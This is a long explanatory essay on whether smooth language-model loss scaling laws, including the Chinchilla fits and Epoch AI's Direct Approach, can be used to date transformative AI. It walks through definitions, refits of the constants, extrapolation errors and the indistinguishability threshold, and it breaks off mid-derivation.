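# Whether smooth loss scaling laws can anchor the date of transformative AI

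## What it would take to get from a loss curve to a date

As developers train language models with more computing power and data, the models' error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve. One kind of formula describes this curve across many orders of magnitude of scale. Some forecasters have used this regularity to estimate when AI will transform the economy or the practice of science. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) proposed one such method, the Direct Approach. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in machine learning, turned it into a model that gives a probability of transformative AI for each coming year.

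The curve plots prediction error against computing power, data or model size. The forecaster has to supply everything else, including any dates and abilities.

### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, units of text about three quarters of an English word long. Given the text so far, a model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In pretraining, software goes through a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to give the token that actually came next a slightly higher probability. Post-training is everything developers do to the model afterwards, including reinforcement learning. To generate text, software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

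The loss (in full, cross-entropy loss) is the model's average surprise at the true tokens. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If that probability was 0.25, the surprise is −ln 0.25, or 1.39 nats, which is 2 bits in base 2. If the probability was 1, the surprise is zero.

A model's surprise at one token is little evidence of how well it predicts text, so researchers average over many tokens. Suppose a model gave the true tokens in a four-token passage probabilities of 0.25, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.01. The surprises are 1.39, 0.69, 0.11 and 4.61 nats, which add up to about 6.8, so the loss is 1.70 nats per token. This is equivalent to choosing each time among about 5.5 equally likely tokens, a number that researchers call the perplexity. Two thirds of the total came from a single token, but the average doesn't show which one. Doubling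 the probability of a true token lowers the total by 0.69 nats whether the token is a comma or the last digit of a sum.

Loss on real text cannot reach zero, because writers make choices that no reader could foresee. Barnett and Besiroglu split the loss into the entropy of the text, which is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, and a remainder that grows with the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. A scaling law, the fitted formula for loss, similarly splits it into a constant E, the irreducible loss, and a reducible loss that shrinks as models and datasets grow.

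### What would count as transformative AI

Transformative AI is harder to define than loss. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings on a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under his more detailed definition, AI would qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing the technology behind such a transition, or if it could perform, at about human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages in 2016. It would also qualify if an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, itself drove the change. None of these criteria requires a machine that can do everything a person can. Open Philanthropy, the funder Karnofsky was writing for, later published a note stressing that it meant an extremely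 large change, because other people use "transformative" for much smaller ones.

Epoch AI defines transformative AI as AI that "if deployed widely, would precipitate a change comparable to the industrial revolution". A system could meet this definition in a laboratory, before the economy had changed at all, whereas Karnofsky's rough definition requires the transition to happen.

A third definition is based on world GDP. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on catastrophic risks with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. A follow-up survey defined transformative AI as any scenario in which world real GDP in some year exceeds 115% of its highest level in any full earlier year. The comparison is with the previous peak so that a rebound after a slump doesn't count. Sustained growth of 15% a year would double world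 output in five years, compared with 37 years at 1.9%, the central assumption in Epoch's model.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) asked researchers about yet another milestone, high-level machine intelligence, which is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

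Wording alone can shift such dates by decades. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the latest round of the same survey series, researchers questioned in December 2024 put the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence at 2042, and the 50% date for when every occupation could be automated at 2098. Both questions concern what machines could do, and the people who ran the survey could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

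The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is even looser. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use it mainly for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. They list rival definitions that range from matching a well-educated adult on cognitive tests to automating AI research. They also distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is used in widespread products, and when it has measurable effects on productivity or employment. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right.

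Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, put superforecasters' estimates of spending and algorithmic progress into Epoch's model, which then gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly for the probability of 15% GDP growth by the same year, the superforecasters said 3.75%. With experts' estimates, the model gave 65%, while the experts' direct answer was 16%. Some of the gap comes from the difference between the two definitions, since a laboratory system could meet Epoch's condition without changing GDP. The definitions probably don't explain all of it, because the model's other inputs were Epoch's own and the forecasters may not have agreed with them.

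### The four links

In Epoch AI's model, transformative AI arrives in the first year that available compute exceeds the estimated compute required. Making that comparison from a loss curve takes four steps, and any loss-based forecast needs some version of them.

1. From year to compute. The forecaster projects how many FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, developers will be able to spend on a training run, and multiplies by the gain from better algorithms to get effective compute. Historical data supply the growth rates; how long the growth will last is a judgement.
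2. From compute to loss. Training runs supply the scaling law, and the forecaster assumes that it will hold for runs many orders of magnitude larger.
3. From loss to ability. Researchers can test what existing models do at a given loss, but what a model will do at a loss nobody has reached is mostly judgement.
4. From ability to transformation. Someone has to decide which ability would be enough to remake the economy or science, and that is judgement almost entirely.

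The links at the start of the chain are thus the best measured. For the third link, Epoch AI polled its own staff on the length of text over which a model must pass for an expert, and on how much slower human judges are than an ideal statistician at spotting the difference. It describes the second number as perhaps the most subjective in the model. For the fourth link, it relied on its view that a machine able to write scientific work indistinguishable from the real thing would likely be transformative, which is reasonable but not derived from any curve.

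A modest error in the third link becomes a large one in the first, because reducing loss takes so much compute. With the exponents that Epoch AI takes from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, halving the reducible loss takes about ninety times the compute. So if two forecasters disagree by a factor of two about the reducible loss at which some ability appears, they disagree by almost two orders of magnitude about the training compute required. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that a year of algorithmic progress divides the compute needed by about three but doesn't change the shape of the curve. At that rate, algorithms alone would need about four years to cover a ninetyfold difference, though growth in spending and hardware shortens that time.

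### Why forecasters turned to loss

Despite these problems, forecasters started from loss because the alternatives were poor. In 2016, Karnofsky looked for trends to extrapolate and found few useful ones. The most relevant work he knew of estimated when affordable computers would match the processing power of a human brain, and he thought this had very limited bearing on what AI would be able to do.

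In her 2020 biological anchors model for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated the compute needed for transformative AI by analogy with brains and other biological quantities. She also considered extrapolating the progress of AI systems directly, but set the idea aside because nobody could say what the vertical axis of such a chart would measure. "Impressiveness" means different things to different people. Barnett quotes her objection in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, the post that introduced the Direct Approach, and proposes loss as the measure.

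Loss has clear advantages as a basis for forecasting. Researchers can measure it directly on AI systems, without relying on neuroscience. It is also continuous, so a model far too weak to do anything useful still adds a point to the curve, whereas a pass-or-fail test would show only that the model failed. Barnett and Besiroglu cite work in which the fitted relationships persist over many orders of magnitude, along with similar laws for other kinds of data and for reinforcement learning. They also thought researchers could test the method on easier tasks, such as chess, long before transformative AI arrived, which forecasts based on the brain did not readily allow.

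In his first attempt, in 2021, Barnett drew a trend line through the perplexities of successive language models and noted when it would cross a level he took to be roughly human. He later decided that he had dismissed an important problem too easily. He had equated the human level with the entropy of natural text, which is the irreducible loss E in the scaling law, and the formula reaches E only with infinite compute. The useful threshold had to be somewhat above E, but the curve does not show how far above. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, he sets out a way to estimate the distance. He remarks that the approach will most likely turn out to be useless for forecasting, though he hoped it would still beat the existing models.

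### What it means to anchor a date

Sarma and colleagues describe the anchor point in compute-based forecasts as an amount of computing, usually an estimate of how much the brain does, that the forecaster matches against future supply. A level of loss can serve as the anchor only if there is some reason to connect it with an ability. One reader of Barnett's *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* objected that this would require data on how people perform on benchmarks (standard tests) and on the range of loss that corresponds to that performance. The reader argued that comparing people and models on loss would not work, because people are probably worse than any GPT model at predicting the next token. Barnett broadly accepted the criticisms but did not think they were devastating.

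Even with an estimate of the required compute, a loss curve can anchor a date only if it narrows the range of plausible years by more than the assumptions needed to use it widen that range. Suppose a forecaster who hasn't considered loss expects transformative AI in 5 to 65 years. She then uses a scaling law and a guess at the right threshold to estimate that it will require 5 to 15 orders of magnitude more effective compute than today's. If effective compute grows tenfold every year, her range shrinks to 5 to 15 years. But if growth could be as slow as tenfold every four years, then even with an equally accurate loss curve her range is 5 to 60 years, almost as wide as the one she started with.

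The starting range of dates is wide enough that even a weak anchor might help. In 2016, Karnofsky considered very high uncertainty the only defensible position, and would commit to little more than a probability of at least 10% for transformative AI within twenty years. But a range can also be narrow because a model leaves out some of the uncertainty. Cotra's model had a range of over 20 orders of magnitude for the required compute, but Barnett complains that it used single values for algorithmic progress and for the fall in hardware prices, which arguably made it look more certain than it should have.

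*Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) describes the output of the Direct Approach as a conditional forecast of an upper bound on the compute needed, the main condition being that scaling laws continue as they have. If compute keeps growing, this bound can be evidence against late dates for transformative AI. It isn't evidence against early dates, because someone may find a method that needs less compute than training a model to imitate human text almost perfectly.

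## How training loss falls with model size, data and compute

The scaling law in Epoch AI's model comes from a DeepMind team, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The team trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. It then fitted one formula to their final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

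N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five letters on the right are constants, which the researchers choose so that the formula matches the measured losses as closely as possible.

E is the irreducible loss, which Hoffmann and colleagues interpret as the entropy of natural text. A/N^α is the penalty for limited model size, since even a perfectly trained model with N parameters predicts worse than an ideal predictor. B/D^β is the penalty for training on only a sample of text, with a limited number of adjustments. With the published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, doubling the parameters removes about 21% of the size penalty, and doubling the tokens removes about 18% of the data penalty. Theory for simpler systems suggests exponents of about one half, which would remove 29% of the corresponding penalty per doubling.

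### From the formula to a compute curve

Forecasters project compute, so they need the loss as a function of compute alone. For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and computing how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes roughly C = 6ND FLOP. With C fixed, a larger model must be trained on less text, and some combination of model size and data gives the lowest loss.

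To find it, substitute D = C/(6N) into the formula, differentiate with respect to N and set the result to zero. This gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

so at the best split the size penalty and the data penalty stand in the fixed ratio β to α, whatever the budget. Solving for N and D shows that the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best amount of text as C^(α/(α+β)). Putting that N back into A/N^α makes the size penalty fall as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The data penalty is always in proportion to it, so it falls at the same rate, and the reducible loss as a whole follows

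L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the published exponents, reducible loss falls as C^−0.154, where C is training compute. Multiplying compute by ten therefore cuts reducible loss by about 30%, and halving that loss takes roughly ninety times the compute.

The curve describes only models whose training compute is split optimally between model size and data. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that about 20 tokens per parameter minimises training loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but that developers often train a smaller model on far more text because it is cheaper to run afterwards. Such a model has a higher loss than the same compute could have achieved, so a forecaster who reads its loss off the curve will get too low a figure.

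### Why the 2020 law gave way

Two years earlier, an OpenAI team had published simpler laws in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Loss fell as N^−0.076 when only model size (N) was limiting, as D^−0.095 when only data (D) was, and as C^−0.050 when compute (C) was allocated optimally. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The formulas had no floor, so they implied that loss would approach zero as scale increased.

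Kaplan and colleagues knew this couldn't be right. They also found that their laws contradicted each other at large scale, where the compute law predicted a lower loss than the data law allowed. The two curves crossed at around a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 1.7 nats per token, give or take about a factor of ten. They described this point as many orders of magnitude away in compute and model size. The crossing is at about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, and by 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues had trained a model with about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

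DeepMind trained Chinchilla to settle a practical disagreement about how to divide extra compute between model size and training data. For a developer with ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by the same factor, about 3.2. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind then used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks. Developers who had followed Kaplan's advice had been building models too big for their training data.

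Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the error in the earlier advice mainly to the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, which developers usually lower towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, so a loss measured partway through was higher than if the run had been planned to end there. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation by reproducing the older law on two datasets and correcting one thing at a time. They closed the gap between the two laws by counting the compute in the model's last layer, shortening the warm-up phase at the start of training and tuning the optimiser separately for each scale, and found that carefully lowering the learning rate was not essential.

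Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy between the 2020 and 2022 laws to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues had left out embedding parameters, which convert tokens into the vectors that a model works with. The embedding share is large in tiny models and becomes negligible as models grow, and the models in the 2020 study ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Pearce and Song used the 2022 law to simulate training runs at those sizes, left out the embeddings, and found that the best model size grew with compute as C^0.74 to C^0.78, close to the exponent of 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had reported. When they trained five very small models themselves, the exponent was 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without embeddings.

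These explanations overlap, since the last layer is part of what the older count omitted. The 2020 curves matter for forecasting because they were smooth and fitted their data well, yet were a poor guide to models a hundred times larger.

### Two fits to the same experiments

The 2022 constants also had errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce them in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). The group included Barnett, who had proposed the Direct Approach with Besiroglu. Because they didn't have the original data, they extracted 240 runs from a figure in the 2022 paper, reading model size and compute from each dot's position and loss from its colour. Fitting the same formula to these points gave E = 1.82 (1.69 in the 2022 paper), A = 482 (406.4), B = 2,085 (410.7), α = 0.348 (0.34) and β = 0.366 (0.28).

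Putting Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens into each version gives the following losses, in nats per token. The middle row uses more precise constants that Besiroglu and colleagues found in comments in the 2022 paper's source files.

| Constants | E | Size penalty | Data penalty | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 | 1.937 |
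| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 0.227 | 1.921 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.157 | 1.974 |

The printed constants and the refit agree on the total to within 2%. They disagree a good deal about how much of it more compute could remove: about 0.25 nats on the printed constants and 0.16 on the refit. The compute exponent changes as well, from 0.154 to 0.178, so halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute instead of 90. A forecast that sets its threshold at some distance above E will therefore depend on which constants it uses. (Epoch AI's page on its model prints A as 306, which seems to be a misprint. It would lower Chinchilla's predicted loss by only about 0.02.)

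The refit is probably closer to the truth. It has a smaller error on 90% of the extracted runs, and it implies a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which is what Chinchilla used and what the 2022 paper's two other methods recommended. The original constants imply about 70. They are also inconsistent with Chinchilla's split in the table. By the derivation above, the ratio of the size penalty to the data penalty should be β/α at the best split. With the printed exponents, that is 0.82, but Chinchilla's ratio is only 0.51. With the refit, the ratio should be 1.05 and is 1.08.

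Besiroglu and colleagues traced the problem to two mistakes. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. The fitting software also stopped too early because it averaged the errors over runs instead of adding them up, as the 2022 team confirmed. The early stop made the original confidence intervals far too narrow. To justify an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of the best model size, the team would have needed around 600,000 training runs. The refit has weaknesses too. It reads each run's loss from a colour, which is precise only to about 0.01, and it leaves out five outlying runs.

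### How well the curve extrapolates

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known successful extrapolation. OpenAI fitted a law with a floor, L = aC^b + c, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the training run began, without using any partial results, and says the prediction was highly accurate. It also predicted GPT-4's scores on some coding problems. Predicting loss across four orders of magnitude of compute is strong evidence, but it comes from one run by one developer. The test text was taken from OpenAI's own code, and the report gives no numerical error.

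Prediction errors are larger across many developers' models. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) gathered losses for 485 models from more than 40 families, each sharing an architecture and training data. They fitted over a thousand scaling laws to the smaller models and predicted the losses of the largest. Their best predictions were typically off by about 4%. They could hardly have done much better, because the same model's loss can vary by up to 3.5% when it is trained from different random starting values. The laws were still clearly useful, since assuming that the largest model would only match the best small one gave an average error of 18%.

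A forecaster has to compare a 4% error with the reducible loss. For Chinchilla, 4% of the total loss is 0.08 nats, which is half of the reducible loss in the refit. By the same refit, lowering the loss by that much would take nearly fifty times the compute.

How well a scaling law extrapolates also depends on how well the small models were tuned. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on a model of 268 million. They varied how many configurations of hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that a developer chooses before training, they tried at each scale. With 4 configurations, no law was visible. With 16, there was still too much noise to estimate one. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Larger models are less sensitive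 to these settings. The share of configurations with a loss close to the best rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. But researchers fit scaling laws to small models because they can't afford to train many large ones.

Delphi, a set of open training runs from 2026, allows a test of longer extrapolation. Will Held and the Marin Community made it, and their report is titled *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit*, according to the model card in FriendliAI's *About Delphi*. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasts of Delphi's seven largest runs, the biggest of which used 333 times as much compute as any run in the fitting data. The Delphi team's own forecast was off by an average of 0.018 nats, while a plain fit of the Chinchilla formula was off by 0.149, about eight times as much. The title's claim therefore holds up, but the result depends heavily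 on the fitting method. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) also finds that predictions of loss from compute on Delphi become inaccurate when the fit leaves out enough of the larger models.

Curves fitted to the same data with the same formula can give very different forecasts. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted a curve to each of four published sets of runs by the usual method, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. The sets included the reconstructed Chinchilla data and Meta's runs for Llama 3. At 300 times the largest training compute in the data, the curves differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. A more thorough search for the best fit narrows the range but doesn't always remove the problem. On artificial data, two curves that both came within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor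 of about 75.

### What the data can say about the irreducible loss

Much of this ambiguity comes from E, the irreducible loss. No training run reaches it, so researchers have to infer it from how the curve bends over the range they can measure. Over that range, a curve that falls quickly toward a high floor can look almost the same as one that falls slowly toward a low floor. The two Chinchilla fits differ in this way, since the refit has a higher E and a larger β.

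The data support including a floor in the law. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted laws to the five smallest models in the open Pythia family and predicted the larger ones. A power law without a floor underestimated the 12-billion-parameter model's loss by half a nat. Adding a floor cut the prediction error on one standard test of text prediction from 22% to 6%, or to 10% for models trained on the corpus with duplicates removed.

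The floor, E, is much harder to locate. Besiroglu and colleagues give it a standard error of 0.03, which is small compared with their estimate of 1.82 but about a fifth of Chinchilla's reducible loss. That error reflects only the scatter of the data and assumes the formula is right. A different formula could change the best estimate of E. *Skaling* (2026) proposes one in which the size and data penalties interact instead of adding up. On one large published set of runs, it cut the error in predicting models larger than those in the fit by about two thirds, though it did little better than the Chinchilla formula on the runs farthest from the fitted range.

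Lourie and colleagues show how much extrapolations can depend on the estimate of irreducible loss, E. Laws fitted to separate samples of 128 runs agreed near the data, but their estimates of E varied widely, and the curves diverged further out. The team also compared two language model designs, one of which was better at every size they trained. When they fitted a separate E for each design, the extrapolated curves eventually crossed, making the other design better at larger sizes, but the curves didn't cross when the designs shared an E.

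The value of E depends on the text and on how the software divides it into tokens, so it is not a property of language in general. E would also include the effect of any regularity that this kind of model could never learn, even if a better kind of model could. Kaplan and colleagues' guess of 1.7 nats for the entropy of text is close to the 1.69 in the 2022 fit, but the two studies used different text and tokens, so the match is little evidence for either figure.

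### When the text runs out

The compute curve assumes that developers can always find more text. If they can't, D stops growing and the loss can't fall below E + B/D^β, however large the model. For 1.4 trillion tokens, this limit is 1.85 nats with the printed constants and 1.89 with the refitted ones. An infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's data would improve on Chinchilla by only about 0.08 nats.

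The text required also grows quickly. If model size and data increase in equal proportion, training with a hundred times the compute requires ten times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated by one of their methods that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 292 trillion tokens, about 200 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on. Their fitted formula gave 1,426 trillion, but it used the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues corrected.

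Choshen and colleagues cite experiments in which up to four passes over the same text gave almost the same loss as fresh text, while many more passes made the loss substantially worse, by as much as 50%. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the 2022 formula to runs short enough not to exhaust their corpus, and it counts repeated tokens in D as if they were new. A forecaster who keeps using the formula after fresh text has run out will therefore predict too low a loss.

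### The trend at the frontier

None of these tests shows the loss trend breaking down as models grow, but few of them used nearly as much compute as the largest training runs. Delphi's biggest run used 10²³ FLOP, about a sixth of what Chinchilla used in 2022. Meta's training budget for Llama 3 was 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 380 times the compute of Delphi's biggest run.

Meta published a set of smaller runs that it used to plan Llama 3, so outsiders can reanalyse them. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Xu, Elmatad and colleagues (2026) found that a common method for estimating the best model size gives biased answers even on noise-free artificial data. Applied to the Llama 3 runs, the method gives a model somewhat too small for its compute budget, an error the paper equates to 6.5% of the training compute. An error of that size costs a developer money but would barely change a forecast. It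 also concerns how to divide compute between model size and data, so it is only weak evidence about whether the loss at full scale matched the prediction.

OpenAI released less in its GPT-4 report, withholding the model's size, its training compute and how the dataset was built, and citing competition and safety as the reasons. The report plots the loss prediction against compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can see that the final point lies on the curve but can't use it in a scaling law of their own. Outsiders can't fully make up for this by measuring the loss of finished models. *Hinted Scaling Laws* reports that loss follows scale much less cleanly in post-trained model families than in Delphi, which has only been pretrained.

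## The Direct Approach: a loss level at which text passes for human

Barnett took the human level for his 2021 trend lines from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Around 1950, Shannon estimated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of entropy per character, partly by having people guess how a text continued. Barnett used results on eight benchmarks and set the target at 0.6 bits. One of his two methods gave dates for reaching the target that ranged from November 2021 to November 2034 and averaged December 2024.

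The 0.6 figure was Shannon's lower bound, which holds for an ideal predictor. The lines therefore extended toward the irreducible loss, which is unreachable, rather than toward human-level loss. Barnett acknowledged at the time that a model with no avoidable error would be superhuman.

The obvious fix is to use the loss that people achieve as the target. *Where is human level on text prediction*, an online discussion, takes a perplexity of 12 as the human level and assumes that a model would need 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute to reach it. If the largest projects kept doubling their compute every 3.4 months, one of them would reach that level around 2027. If developers waited for falling costs to bring the price down to $1 billion, they would reach it in 2038.

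*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) argues that that figure is unsound. It comes from a 2017 study in which people rated how human sentences seemed but did not predict any text. The researchers fitted a cubic curve relating the ratings to the perplexity of the weak models of the time, then extrapolated far beyond those models to get a "human" value.

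### People are poor next-token predictors

Shlegeris and colleagues tested people on next-token prediction, the task language models are trained to do. Sixty participants, including staff and advisers of the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, read random web pages one token at a time and guessed each token before seeing it. They were right on 29% of 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%.

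Part of the gap may arise because tokens are often fragments of words, which people aren't used to handling. The gap shrank considerably when the team counted only whole-word tokens. But this filter also tends to remove rare names, which people may find harder to predict than common words.

Accuracy is a different measure from loss, and nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens. So in a second experiment, the team showed 54 people the start of a text and two candidate tokens, the true one and one that a small model had generated, and asked how likely each was. From the ratios between many such pairs of answers, it estimated the probability that people gave to the true token. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, an earlier write-up of the same work, reports that people did worse than even a two-layer toy model.

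This second result is weaker evidence. It rests on 120 places in texts and assumes that everyone has the same probabilities in mind. The estimate of participants' loss may be too high, because they could choose among only eleven levels of confidence and people are bad at stating calibrated probabilities. However, the method tends to underestimate loss when it samples few candidate tokens. Shannon's old figures correspond to a perplexity of 7 to 60 per token, better than the participants', but his two subjects may have been more skilled or more practised.

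Even so, the accuracy result is enough to rule out human performance at next-token prediction as a threshold. By that standard, models passed human level at about the size of GPT-1, which was not transformative. Writing a paragraph requires finding only one sensible way to continue, while achieving low loss requires giving reasonable probability to all the ways that some writer might have continued, including choices of wording and punctuation that don't affect whether the paragraph makes sense. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models' advantage may partly reflect how much general knowledge they store, and that a system can predict tokens better than people do and still be poor at planning.

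### How much text an ideal judge needs

In Barnett and Besiroglu's approach, people instead have the task of distinguishing human text from machine text. Barnett told a critic that the approach "has almost nothing to do with human-level abilities to predict tokens".

The method starts from an identity in information theory. If p is the true distribution of text and q is the model's, then

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

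The left side is the loss and H(p) is the entropy of the text. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average over real text of ln(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the true distribution and the model assign to each token. If the scaling law's constant E equals the entropy, the reducible loss equals the divergence.

The divergence D is also the rate at which a reader can gather evidence about who wrote a text. A judge who knows both distributions exactly might start with even odds on whether a person or the model wrote it. For each token she reads, she adds ln(p/q) to her log odds that a person wrote the text. If a person did write it, her log odds rise by D per token on average.

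Suppose one coin is fair and another lands heads 59% of the time. The judge is watching the fair coin but has to work out which one it is. Each head changes her log odds in favour of "fair" by ln(0.5/0.59), or −0.166, and each tail by ln(0.5/0.41), or +0.198, for an average gain of 0.0165 per toss. She stops when she is 90% sure either way, which is odds of 9 to 1, or log odds of ±2.20. She is right nine times in ten, so her log odds when she stops average 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76. She therefore needs about 1.76 / 0.0165 = 107 tosses on average.

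This procedure is called the sequential probability ratio test, and no other reaches the same reliability with fewer observations on average. Applied to text with 90% confidence, it gives

tokens needed ≈ 1.76 / D

The constants printed in Hoffmann et al. give Chinchilla a reducible loss of 0.247 nats, so an ideal judge would need only about 7 tokens to tell the model's output from web text. So few would be enough because this judge knows the exact probability of every continuation a human writer might choose.

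Unlike coin tosses, tokens are not independent. To apply the formula to text, Barnett and Besiroglu assume that language is stationary, meaning that its statistics don't change with position in the text, and ergodic, meaning that they can be estimated from one long enough sample. Under those assumptions, a theorem guarantees that the average evidence per token converges to a fixed value.

### Human judges and the length of a paper

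Real judges need more text. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a person moves towards the right answer just as the ideal judge does but more slowly, by a constant multiple that they call the slowdown factor. The k-performance of a model is then the number of tokens that an expert human judge needs to tell its output reliably from an expert's:

k = 1.76 × s / D

where s is the slowdown factor. Epoch AI gave s a median of 53.1, with a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th percentile of 290, after polling its own staff. With a slowdown of 53.1, Chinchilla's text would pass for about 380 tokens, a little under 300 words.

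Barnett and Besiroglu's report describes an experiment that could measure the slowdown factor. In the meantime, Barnett suggests a rough way to guess it. Someone who thinks that Chinchilla reasons coherently over the length of a tweet, but not over a short blog post, should put the factor between 10 and 50. One reader applied this to ChatGPT and got 25 to 75. However, this shortcut relies on judging whether a text is coherent, not whether an expert can tell that a machine wrote it. A perfectly coherent text may still have a recognisable style.

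The last input is the length of text over which the model has to pass for human. Barnett and Besiroglu expect that software is most likely to transform the world by automating science, so they chose the length of a scientific paper. Epoch AI uses an average of 8.4 pages at 500 words a page, or about 5,600 tokens. If a judge needs more text than that to distinguish the model's writing from a human's, the model's papers pass for human.

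### Sufficient but not necessary

Barnett summarizes the argument as "indistinguishability implies competence". If a model's papers contained worse reasoning than a scientist's, a judge could use the difference to identify them. So if no judge can tell the papers apart, the model's reasoning must be as good as the scientist's.

The reverse doesn't hold, as Barnett stresses, because a model can be better than any person and still be very easy to recognise. Convergence Analysis, a research group that published a detailed study of the method in 2024, illustrates the argument with chess. Most games end in under 100 moves, so a program that a grandmaster could identify only after 250 moves must play like a grandmaster. But a grandmaster might identify a much stronger program within one game because it plays too well.

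Barnett and Besiroglu treat the resulting compute figure as an upper bound because a developer could get the same abilities without copying all the quirks of human prose, and AI could transform the economy without writing papers. Epoch AI calls the bound soft and thinks it is unlikely to exceed the real requirement by more than a few orders of magnitude if current kinds of models remain the main approach.

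The sufficiency argument has a gap, though, because it works for an ideal judge and the threshold uses a human one. At a slowdown of 53.1, the target for a 5,600-token paper is

D = 1.76 × 53.1 / 5,600 ≈ 0.017 nats per token

which is about the difference between the two coins above. An ideal judge would be 90% sure after some 105 tokens. By the end of the paper she would have gathered 93 nats of evidence, or odds of about 10⁴⁰ to 1. A model at this threshold therefore still differs from scientists in ways that are plain to see for anyone who knows where to look, and the human judge merely fails to notice in time. The differences may be harmless matters of style, or they may be mistakes in reasoning that would only show when somebody relied on the paper.

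### From the target to compute

We can convert the target, a reducible loss of 0.017, into compute by using the scaling law's best split, where the size penalty and the data penalty are in the ratio β to α. With the printed constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, the size penalty has to fall to 0.0075 nats and the data penalty to 0.0091. That takes about 83 trillion parameters and 41 quadrillion tokens, and six times their product is 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted in 2024, reaching the target takes about 45 trillion parameters and 600 trillion tokens, or 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

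The two fits nearly agree about Chinchilla's total loss but differ here by a factor of more than a hundred. They also imply very different text requirements, about 30,000 times as many tokens as DeepMind used for Chinchilla with the older constants and about 430 times as many with the refit.

Small changes in the target have large effects. Since the reducible loss falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), turning the relation around gives

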